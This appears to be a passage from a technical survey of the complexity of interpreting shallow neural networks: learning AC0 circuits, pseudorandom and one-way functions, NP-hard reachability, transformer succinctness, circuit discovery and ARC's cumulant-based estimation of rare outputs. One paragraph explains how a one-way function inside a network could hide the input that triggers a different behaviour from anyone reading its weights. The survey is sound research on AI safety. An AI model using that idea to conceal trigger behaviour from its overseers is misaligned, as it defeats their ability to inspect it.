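total squared weight of groups larger than t ≤ 2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20)

The weight of a group measures how closely the function matches the parity of that group, and small AC0 circuits match the parities of large groups very poorly. Håstad (2012), in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, later proved that for a fixed depth and polynomial size, the agreement beyond chance shrinks almost exponentially with the number of bits. The inequality is stronger than a limit on each group's weight, because there are so many large groups that even tiny weights could add up to a lot.

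An observer can therefore ignore the large groups. 100 inputs form 2¹⁰⁰ groups, but only 166,751 of them have three members or fewer. To estimate a group's weight, the observer takes random input strings, multiplies the function's output on each string by the product of the inputs in the group, and averages the results. The estimated weights are then the coefficients of a polynomial whose sign predicts the output for new strings.

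The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent of n is a power of log n. With n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, far below the 10³⁰¹ rows of a full table but still too many steps for any computer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can reduce this to polynomial time, according to *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022). The same paper shows that, for circuits of a given size and depth, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of n. Most of the work is therefore in processing the examples rather than collecting them.

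A forward pass with fixed precision is in AC0, so the theorem applies to it in principle, but the inequality gives no information about a circuit that large. For a circuit with 10¹³ gates and only ten levels, the theorem guarantees that groups larger than t hold at most a tenth of the squared weight only when t is at least about 6 × 10²⁹, which is far more than the number of bits in any text. Even for a circuit with 1,000 gates and two levels, t must be at least about 82,000.

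The method also requires input strings drawn uniformly at random. Real text is a tiny fraction of all token sequences, so a formula that is right on 99% of random strings could be wrong on every meaningful sentence. It is less serious if the function only roughly matches a circuit in the class. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (2026) recounts that later researchers extended the method to such functions by fitting a low-degree polynomial to the examples.

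### Pseudorandom functions in TC0

For TC0, the class with threshold gates, cryptography gives strong evidence that no comparable method exists. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with its secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs were chosen at random, even if the algorithm can request the outputs for any inputs.

AC0 contains no such functions, as Linial and colleagues show with a simple test. An observer requests the output for a random string, flips one randomly chosen bit, and requests the output again. For a random function with one-bit outputs, the output changes half the time. For an AC0 circuit of fixed depth d with n inputs, the chance of a change is at most about (log n)ᵈ/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

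Naor and Reingold (2004), in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, built pseudorandom functions that are in TC0. The key consists of a large prime P, a number g, and random numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. For an input with bits x₁ to xₙ, one multiplies a₀ by every aᵢ whose bit is a one, and raises g to the resulting power:

f(x) = g^(a₀ · product of the aᵢ with xᵢ = 1) mod P

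A toy version has P = 23, g = 2, a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2, a₂ = 5 and a₃ = 7. The input 100 gives the exponent 3 × 2 = 6, and 2⁶ = 64 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. The input 101 gives the exponent 42 and the output 6, and 111 gives the exponent 210 and the output 2. An observer could try every key with numbers this small, but Naor and Reingold prove that when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, the outputs look random if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. The assumption is that someone who knows g, gᵃ and gᵇ cannot efficiently tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. A related construction is secure if factoring large numbers is hard.

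Threshold circuits can do the calculation in constant depth, even though multiplying many numbers and then computing a large power seems serial. Constant depth is enough to multiply a whole list of numbers, and the power also becomes a product if the circuit stores g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on in advance, because any power of g is a product of some of these. Naor and Reingold needed five levels of threshold gates, and Krause and Lucks later reduced this to four, but the circuits have an impractical number of gates. Two levels are not enough for any pseudorandom function, and Naor and Reingold left three as an open question.

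If threshold circuits of constant depth can compute a pseudorandom function, no efficient algorithm can learn all such circuits from examples. An algorithm that predicted the outputs for new inputs better than chance would distinguish the function from a random one. Naor and Reingold credit Valiant with this observation. They note that it holds even when the learner chooses its own inputs, and for almost any distribution of test inputs. Constant-depth transformers can carry out any TC0 computation with suitable weights, so the result applies to them too.

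It depends on assumptions that a large quantum computer would break, because such a machine could factor large numbers and solve the Diffie–Hellman problem. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) instead derives pseudorandomness in TC0 from lattice problems, which no known quantum algorithm solves quickly.

### One-way functions that read four bits at a time

Some questions about a function can be very hard to answer even when the function has a short, complete description. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can usually find an input that produces a given output. *Cryptography in NC0* (Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, 2006) shows how to convert any one-way function in NC1 into one where each output bit depends on at most four input bits. Most of the common cryptographic assumptions imply that NC1 contains one-way functions.

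The construction replaces the output f(x) with a randomised encoding of it, computed from x and additional random bits. One can recover f(x) from the encoding, but nothing else about x. An algorithm that inverted the encoding could therefore invert f as well. Given an output of f, one would make a random encoding of it, run the algorithm on that encoding, and read off x.

One version of the encoding starts from Barrington's list of rearrangements s₁, …, sₘ, each of which depends on only one input bit. It picks random rearrangements r₁, r₂, … and outputs s₁r₁, r₁⁻¹s₂r₂, r₂⁻¹s₃r₃ and so on. The r's cancel between neighbours when these entries are multiplied, so the encoding gives the original product and reveals nothing else. The same cancellation is used to show that the A5 product is hard on random lists. Each entry depends on one input bit and at most two random rearrangements, however deep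 the original circuit was.

To get down to four bits, Applebaum and colleagues first encode the function as sums, modulo 2, of products of at most three bits. They then split up each sum. Take abc + def + ghi, which depends on nine bits. With random bits r₁, r₂, r₃, s₁ and s₂, the encoding consists of six outputs:

abc + r₁, def + r₂, ghi + r₃, r₁ + s₁, s₁ + r₂ + s₂, s₂ + r₃

Each depends on at most four bits. Every random bit occurs twice, so adding all six outputs gives the original sum.

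Each output bit of such a function has a table of 16 rows. For a function with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, naming the four inputs of an output bit takes about 40 bits and the table another 16, so the whole function fits into 7 kilobytes. An observer without this list could reconstruct it from examples by testing each of the 41 billion possible groups of four inputs against every output. With the complete list, the observer can easily compute the output for any input. But if the function is one-way, the list gives no efficient way to find an input that produces a given output, and trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs is infeasible.

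Three input bits per output may be enough. Applebaum and colleagues construct such a one-way function under the assumption that decoding random linear codes is hard. Two bits are too few, because fast algorithms can then always invert the function by solving a kind of logical puzzle. Goldreich had earlier proposed an even simpler candidate, described in *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025), in which each output applies the same small function to a few randomly chosen inputs. Its security is a conjecture that does not follow from any well-known assumption.

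### What someone with the key or the weights can know

A pseudorandom function is hard to learn only for someone who sees nothing but its inputs and outputs. Anyone with the key can explain it with a one-line formula and a list of numbers. If the inputs and P are 2,048 bits long and the exponents 256 bits, the key is about 66 kilobytes, while a table of the function would have 2²⁰⁴⁸ rows. So Naor and Reingold's results show that an observer cannot in general recover a shallow circuit's behaviour from examples, but they don't show that any circuit lacks a short explanation. Only the counting argument shows that typical circuits lack one, and it doesn't identify a particular example.

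Interpretability researchers who work with open weights are in a better position than such an observer. In the natural circuit for the Naor–Reingold function, the numbers in the key are constants built into the gates. Finding them among billions of other numbers might take a lot of work, but the proof does not rule it out.

Hiding the key from someone reading the code would require obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that it still works but its code reveals little more than its inputs and outputs do. Neither the pseudorandom functions nor the four-bit one-way functions provide obfuscation.

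A one-way function can hide the input that triggers a behavior without any obfuscation. Suppose a network applies such a function to part of its input and behaves differently if the result matches a stored value. A person who reads the weights could find and fully describe this comparison, yet still be unable to produce an input that triggers the different behavior.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network that computes a pseudorandom function without access to its key. Training is an efficient algorithm that learns from examples, so if the function is secure, a network trained on its inputs and outputs will do no better than chance on new ones. A person who knows the key could still set the weights by hand, and training for some other purpose could in principle leave a network with parts that scramble their input in a similar way. The theorems therefore establish that shallow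 networks can contain such computations, but experiments on trained networks are needed to find out how often they do.

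## How hard it is to find or check an explanation of a shallow network

Someone who can read all of a network's weights still has to find a short description of the network, such as a small set of units responsible for a behaviour, and check that the description holds for untested inputs. Both steps are hard in the worst case, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

### A logical formula in one hidden layer

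One of the simplest claims about a network is that it never produces a certain output. Checking this claim means determining whether any permitted input leads to that output, which is called the reachability problem. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of NP, and most theorists believe that no such method exists.

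The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each clause of the formula is an OR of three variables, some of them negated, and all the clauses must be true. The network has one input per variable, ranging continuously from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its hidden units are ReLUs, which replace a negative sum with zero.

Each variable x gets two hidden units, max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½). Together they give the distance between x and ½, which reaches ½ only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Each clause gets one unit that detects a violation. For "X₀ or X₁ or X₂", this unit computes max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 if all three variables are false and 0 if any of them is true. A negated variable enters the sum as 1 − x. The output adds the variable units and subtracts the clause units:

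output = Σ (distance of each input from ½) − Σ (violation of each clause)

With n variables, the output is at most n/2. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is violated, so the network can output n/2 if and only if some assignment makes the formula true.

The formula (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃) has four variables and three clauses, so the network has 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 hidden units and the target output is 2. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) violates the second clause and gives 1, while (1, 1, 1, 0) satisfies all three clauses and gives 2. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 600 hidden units, and evaluating that network takes about 3,000 operations. But finding out whether its output can reach 50 requires determining whether any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments satisfies the formula.

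Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is one of three numbers (one negative, one positive and zero), but the networks in their proof have eight layers.

For networks of this kind, extra layers don't move the problem into a harder class either. Once it is fixed which ReLUs are active and which give zero, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a suitable input or show that none exists. A network with k ReLUs therefore takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs, however the ReLUs are divided into layers. With 20 ReLUs that is about a million linear programs, and with 600 about 10¹⁸⁰.

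Comparing a network with a proposed description is also a reachability problem. If the description is itself a small network, one can subtract its output from the original's and ask whether any input makes the difference exceed some tolerance. One such input refutes the description, but theorists expect that many correct descriptions have no comparably short proof.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows that testing a classifier on sample images can understate how many inputs it needs. His digit classifier reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to determine every answer on 510 held-out images, but 15 are necessary over all 4.3 billion combinations of values. Simas could cover every combination because the classifier is a decision tree, which let him compare its leaves instead of its inputs. He proves that, for a model given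 as an arbitrary circuit, checking whether even one input is unnecessary is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

### Small transformers that accept only enormous texts

The networks in these proofs have a fixed number of inputs, whereas a transformer can in principle read a text of any length. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that this can make even basic questions about a transformer much harder than NP.

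A transformer can be treated as a yes-or-no test that accepts a text if a weighted sum of the numbers at the last position is positive. The set of texts it accepts is its language. Succinctness compares how much space different formalisms need to describe the same language. One formalism is exponentially more succinct than another if, for some family of languages, its descriptions stay small while the shortest descriptions in the other grow exponentially.

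The comparison includes finite automata, recurrent networks and formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a text through statements about its positions, with operators such as "since" and "until". For example, one formula combines three conditions: the last letter is b, every b comes directly after an a, and every a except one at the start comes directly after a b. The texts that meet all three are ab, abab, ababab and so on. People can read short LTL formulas, so formula size is a rough guide to how briefly one could explain a transformer in LTL.

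The attention in the proof is simpler than in real models. Each position copies the vector of the position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. If several positions tie, the layer takes either the leftmost or the rightmost. The model has no position encodings, only masks that restrict attention to earlier or later positions. The results hold when every number has a constant number of bits.

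Bergsträßer and colleagues make a transformer accept only long texts by having it check a counter. With four bits, the text starts 0000a#0001b#0010a# and continues up to 1111. At each #, the transformer looks back to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. It also checks that the count starts at all zeros and ends at all ones. An N-bit counter takes a transformer of size polynomial in N, but the shortest text it accepts has 2ᴺ blocks, which is more than a million for 20 bits.

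The full construction repeats this count many times to form a grid. Each run from all zeros to all ones is a row, and the number in a block gives its column. A position can find the cell in the same column of the previous row because that cell is the most recent one with the same number. The attention score counts matching bits, so cells in the same column score highest, and attention selects the rightmost of them.

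The transformer can therefore compare every cell with its neighbour in the row and with the cell in the previous row. These checks are enough to ensure that successive rows record successive states of a computer's memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a machine that counts in binary with 2ⁿ digits, and their transformer accepts only a record of the complete count. For n = 10, the counter has 1,024 digits, so the record has more than 10³⁰⁸ rows.

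The other formalisms need far more space to describe this language. If a finite automaton accepts anything, it accepts some text shorter than its number of states, so an automaton for this language needs more than 10³⁰⁸ states. A recurrent network with b bits of hidden state can be in at most 2ᵇ states, so it needs at least about 2ⁿ bits. For n = 30, that is about a billion bits, or 134 megabytes.

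| Description of the same language | Size as n grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer | polynomial |
| LTL formula | at least exponential |
| Recurrent network | at least exponential |
| Finite automaton | at least doubly exponential |

For LTL and automata, the gaps cannot be wider. Bergsträßer and colleagues convert every transformer of this type into an LTL formula of at most exponential size, which gives an automaton of at most doubly exponential size. The recurrent network is at a disadvantage partly because it has to carry everything it needs in its hidden state, while the transformer can look back at the whole text. The comparison does not count the memory needed to store that text.

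### Emptiness and equivalence

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a transformer accepts any text at all. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that it is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a machine can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle already known to be EXPSPACE-complete. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of square tiles with numbered edges can fill a grid of 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows so that all touching edges match. A small transformer can check a proposed tiling with lookups along rows and columns, so deciding whether it accepts anything solves the puzzle. Exponential memory is also enough, because one can convert any transformer of this type into an LTL formula and use a known method to decide whether any text satisfies it.

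Checking whether two transformers accept the same texts is just as hard, because one of them could be a transformer that rejects everything. For deterministic finite automata, both problems take only polynomial time.

Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem, and the proof does not depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Therefore, no general procedure can quickly check whether two transformers of this kind are equivalent.

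However, the number of layers in the construction grows polynomially with N. To read the counter, for example, the transformer passes the bits along one position at a time, which takes N attention operations in a row. The width and vocabulary also grow with N. The proof therefore doesn't establish EXPSPACE-hardness for transformers with a fixed number of layers, such as Gemma 3 1B, which has 26.

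It also needs texts far longer than any real model's context window. A row of the grid with a ten-bit counter takes 12,288 tokens, so Gemma's context window fits only two complete rows. If we consider only texts that fit in a model's context window, the problem is back in NP, because a single forward pass can confirm that the model accepts a given text.

The complexity of checking emptiness depends even on how attention breaks ties. If attention looks only at earlier positions and always takes the leftmost of the tied ones, the complexity drops to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in exponential time. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of ordinary softmax attention for future work. They also leave open whether training finds such succinct transformers, and suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode large counters and might be easier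 to verify.

### The search for model circuits

Interpretability researchers often explain a model's behaviour by looking for the circuit that produces it. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) define many versions of this search as computational problems. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are similar to the feed-forward layers of a transformer, and treat each neuron as a separate component.

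| Query | What one wants to find |
|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Neurons that reproduce the output on their own |
| Necessary circuit | Neurons that belong to every minimal sufficient circuit |
| Ablation | Neurons whose removal changes the network's output |
| Patching | Neurons that change the output when they take their values from another input |
| Robustness | Whether the behaviour survives the removal of any set of neurons below a given size |

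A query for an explanation can be local, covering a known set of inputs, or global, covering all of them. It can also limit the number of neurons. For a single input, one might ask whether some set of 20 of a network's 1,000 neurons is enough to produce the same output. Any one set can be checked by running its 20 neurons, but there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many variants of this problem are NP-hard.

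In the global version, an explanation is harder both to find and to check. The problem is to decide whether there is a set of neurons that matches the network for every input, so checking even one candidate means ruling out a counterexample among all inputs. Problems of this "there is … for every" form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe is larger than NP. Adolfi and colleagues show that some of their queries are as hard as any problem in that class.

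A small depth doesn't make the search for a sufficient circuit tractable. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to depth. Under a standard assumption, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of the depth multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. One example is a running time of 2 to the power of the depth multiplied by the network's size, which would be practical for a network with ten layers. Approximation doesn't help in general either. For many of the queries, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, and allowing the algorithm to fail occasionally doesn't change this.

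An earlier paper, *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), did find an advantage for shallow networks. It studied questions about inputs instead of neurons, such as how few inputs have to change to flip a network's answer. When only a few inputs may change, the problem falls into harder classes for deeper networks, in a hierarchy that theorists expect to be strict. But the problem can still be intractable for shallow networks. If any number of inputs may change, it includes deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, which one hidden layer is enough to encode.

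Some weaker queries are tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and switch them off in sequence. The behaviour is intact with every neuron on and gone with every neuron off, so at some point switching off one more neuron breaks it. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons still on just before that point form a quasi-minimal circuit, though it may also contain any number of neurons that the behaviour doesn't need.

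### Heuristic search in large models

A proof of NP-hardness only shows that no fast method works for every network, and the networks in these proofs have formulas built into their weights. A trained model might be much easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know little about which special properties they could rely on. Existing search methods also often give different results from each other and find circuits that do not behave like the model, which Adolfi and colleagues take as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. These failures are weak evidence, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

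Heuristic searches do run on large models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have applied a method that learns which connections to remove to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, handles models with up to nine billion. It records the model's internal values on many inputs, then represents each component as a weighted sum of a few earlier ones. On a benchmark of 16 artificial tasks and one real one, it recovered the known circuits about as accurately as leading methods that intervene in the model, and took much less time.

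CircuitLasso is faster, but its results are less closely tied to the model's behaviour. A weighted sum can only approximate the nonlinear computation in a transformer, and Yin and colleagues describe their result as a map of the strongest dependencies. It also doesn't directly test whether the selected components reproduce the model's output.

### Model circuits with proofs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits with proofs for small image classifiers. They give the same image to the full network and to a copy in which only the circuit's components are active. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every image in a small region around the original. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component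 at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the full network within that tolerance.

They compared this with the same search using sampled images instead of proofs. The networks came from standard tests for verifiers and classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Each filter detects one pattern across the image.

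| Image set | Circuit size, sampled / proved | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19% | 0.3 seconds / 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 47% | 0.2 seconds / 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 / 29.6 | 28% | 0.1 seconds / 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 / 6.8 | 10% | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes |

The proved circuits all held throughout the region, and on average they needed at most about three more components than the sampled ones. On each of the four image sets, more than half of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region. Sampling was therefore not a reliable way to check a circuit here, even close to the tested images.

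These circuits have the inactive components fixed at zero, though the components might never all be zero at once when the network runs. Hadad and colleagues therefore also proved a guarantee that holds for any values the inactive components take on images in a region. With this guarantee, the search took between 3 and 90 minutes, and the largest circuits had about 66 filters.

A circuit that provably matches the network may still not be the simplest explanation. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network that combines six components by exclusive-or and always outputs its second input, x₂. One component is x₂, which is enough by itself. Two others, x₁ and "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", also give x₂ when combined. Neither is enough alone, so a search that ended with this pair could not remove anything further, even though x₂ by itself is a simpler explanation.

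To find out how close a circuit is to the smallest possible size, they look for small sets of components where any matching circuit must include at least one component from each set. These sets give a lower limit on the circuit's size. Computing the limit is an NP-complete problem, but existing solvers often handle it well in practice. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search met the limit, which proves that no smaller matching circuit exists.

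The verifier is the main obstacle to using this method on larger models. Removing components one at a time takes at least one proof per component, and Gemma 3 1B has about 180,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layers alone. Each proof would also have to cover a far larger network. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models, but they expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve.

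The proofs also cover only small regions around chosen images. Outside those regions, the 16 neurons of a typical MNIST circuit could classify a digit differently from the full network. And proving that these neurons are sufficient doesn't show what each one computes.

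## Predicting average behaviour without running the network on samples

Guaranteeing how a network behaves on every input takes a lot of computation even when the network is small, but finding its average behaviour over inputs can take much less. The strongest evidence that a shallow, wide network is easy to predict concerns such averages and comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input.

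The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention layers. Each has L hidden layers of n units, and its inputs and outputs are lists of n numbers. The weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common choice before training starts. The numbers in each input are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs for one particular network. Averaging over networks as well would always give zero, because the weights in the last layer are equally likely to be negative or positive.

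The usual method is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. The squared error is proportional to 1/N, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² passes. Each pass multiplies vectors by n × n matrices, so the total work is of order n²/ε² for a fixed number of layers. With four hidden layers of 256 units, reaching an error of 1% of the output's typical variation takes 10,000 passes, or about 6.6 billion operations.

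### One ReLU unit by hand

If the sum Y that enters a ReLU unit is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's average output is an integral with a simple answer:

E[max(0, Y)] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The average of the squared output is ½, because negative values of Y contribute nothing and positive values contribute half of Y's variance. The variance of the output is therefore ½ − 0.399² ≈ 0.341, so sampling would need about 341,000 draws to estimate the average output with a standard error of 0.001.

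If the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area to its left. This formula gives the exact average output of any network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Any weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian, so one can compute each hidden unit's average and then take the weighted sum of those averages. Extreme values can be hard to find even when the average is easy to compute, because deciding whether an output can reach a given value is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

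The calculation is no longer exact with a second hidden layer, because that layer's inputs have passed through ReLUs and are no longer Gaussian. Suppose two units in the first layer receive Gaussian sums with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.6. A unit in the second layer adds the first unit's output and subtracts half of the second's. Its sum has a mean of 0.199 and, by the approximation described below, a variance of 0.276. Treating the sum as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.324, but the true average is 0.261. The approximation is poor because this sum of two ReLU outputs is far from Gaussian (it is exactly zero about 35% of the time). A sum of 256 outputs with random weights is much closer to Gaussian.

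### Carrying statistics from layer to layer

Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which applies this calculation to whole layers and also corrects for the departure from the bell curve. Cumulants extend the mean and the covariance to larger groups of variables. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For three variables, the definition is

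E[XYZ] = κ[X]κ[Y]κ[Z] + κ[X]κ[Y,Z] + κ[Y]κ[X,Z] + κ[Z]κ[X,Y] + κ[X,Y,Z]

so the third-order cumulant κ[X,Y,Z] is the part of the average product that means and covariances do not account for. A Gaussian distribution has no cumulants above the second order.

The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0. It then computes the cumulants up to a chosen order K after each matrix and each activation function, and returns the means of the outputs.

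The weight matrices are easy to handle and add no error of their own. A weight matrix W turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. A third-order cumulant has three indices, one for each unit involved, and needs one multiplication by W for each index.

The activation functions require an approximation. A Hermite expansion writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other under a given Gaussian. For a ReLU and the standard Gaussian, it begins

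max(0, y) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5y + 0.199(y² − 1)

The constant is the average output, and the later terms determine how the outputs of different units vary together. If two units receive Gaussian sums with variance 1 and covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is

0.25C + 0.080C² + smaller terms

For C = 0.6, the first term gives 0.150 and the first two give 0.179, while the exact value is 0.180. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256. At that covariance, the second term is 2% of the first, so the second-order algorithm leaves it out.

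This shortcut fails when the two units are the same, because C is then the variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. The first term gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. The algorithm therefore calculates variances directly, as in the hand example. For higher orders, it handles repeated indices similarly, by expanding powers of the activation function.

A second correction applies when K is odd. Some cumulants of order K + 1, those in which every index appears an even number of times, are then too large to ignore. With K = 1, for example, these are the variances. The algorithm stores only their total. Wu and colleagues also ran a version with neither correction, and its error did not shrink with width.

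For third-order cumulants and above, the formula for the activation step sums over diagrams, each representing one way that smaller groups of units can link the larger group together. Wu and colleagues keep only the diagrams that matter most in wide networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* uses the term deduction–projection for this general pattern, in which the estimator alternates between an exact step and a simplification that keeps its description from growing exponentially.

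### Error, cost and depth

Tracking one more order of cumulants multiplies the running time by about n and divides the squared error by about n. Sampling offers the same exchange, since n times as many samples also reduce the squared error by a factor of n. The gain comes from a cheaper starting point. For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm is at least as fast as sampling, up to constant factors. A factorised version, which stores the highest-order cumulants in a more compact form, takes time of order n/ε². That is n times faster than sampling, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². At width 256, the condition corresponds roughly to the accuracy of 65,000 samples or more. (In both results, ε may shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.)

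The experiments used ReLU networks, which the proofs don't cover, with widths of up to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues ran each network on 17 billion samples to find the true averages. At width 256, the factorised algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and of 10 to 100 with four. With four layers, the best result took less than a hundredth of the operations sampling needed for the same error. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

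The results are less favourable when measured in seconds. ARC's code still beats sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but it is often slower in deeper ones because it spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. Wu and colleagues expect a better implementation to fix this.

Depth is a more basic limitation. The error of sampling doesn't grow with the number of layers, but each layer of cumulant propagation adds approximation errors to those of the layers before it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single output, is at most

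c · (L/n)ᴷ

where c depends only on K. Their measurements roughly fit this. If c were 1, the factorised third-order algorithm would compare with sampling as follows, using the published operation counts:

| Width and hidden layers | Samples that give the same error | Operations for those samples | Operations for cumulant propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 wide, 2 layers | 2.1 million | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
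| 256 wide, 4 layers | 262,000 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 256 wide, 8 layers | 33,000 | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 256 wide, 32 layers | 512 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 5.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,024 wide, 16 layers | 262,000 | 8.8 × 10¹² | 8.9 × 10¹² |

The value of c is a guess, but the first three rows match the experiments on where the advantage disappears. With eight layers, the real algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse.

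The last two rows use network dimensions from a public contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) invited outsiders to improve on ARC's algorithms, starting with networks 256 units wide and 8 layers deep. The first competitive phase increased the depth to 32 layers, with a budget of about 65,000 forward passes per network. Contestants could use any method, including sampling.

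AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods of the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, lists methods that propagate moments or cumulants as "closed as a competitor". One entry, described in *Phase 1 write-up*, ran samples through the first 31 layers and used a Gaussian calculation only for the last layer, with some further corrections. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

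These results support the idea that a shallow network is easier to predict, when depth is measured relative to width. Extra width adds work to every forward pass and makes the statistical description more accurate. In Gemma 3 1B, the ratio of blocks to the width of the residual stream is 1 to 44. This is between the ratios for the networks with four and eight hidden layers in ARC's tests, so by this ratio alone Gemma would be a borderline case. But unlike those networks, Gemma has attention layers, takes text as input, and has trained weights.

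### Rare events

ARC is mainly interested in outcomes too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose an output exceeds a threshold once in a million inputs. A test with 5,695 samples has a 99.4% chance of missing it, in which case the estimate is zero. A single hit would make the estimate about 176 times the true probability. When a probability is below 1/N, always estimating zero gives a smaller expected squared error than estimating it from N samples.

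Wu and colleagues tested this with networks of width 256 whose fourth and last activation function outputs 1 if its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. Third-order cumulant propagation used about as many operations as 5,695 forward passes. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695. It remained better than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695, where no method did much better than always estimating zero.

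Third-order cumulants matter here because a small asymmetry can greatly change the tail of a distribution. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3 with a probability of 0.135%. Adding a skewness of 0.1 raises this to about 0.19% without changing the mean or variance. In the experiments, estimating the mean, variance and third cumulant of the final input from samples gave more accurate results than estimating only the mean and variance and assuming a Gaussian shape. Computing the cumulants from the weights was more accurate still.

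These probabilities depend on the input distribution. An event that occurs once in a billion Gaussian inputs could be common under another distribution, and the Gaussian estimate does not rule that out.

### Counting the inputs that satisfy a formula

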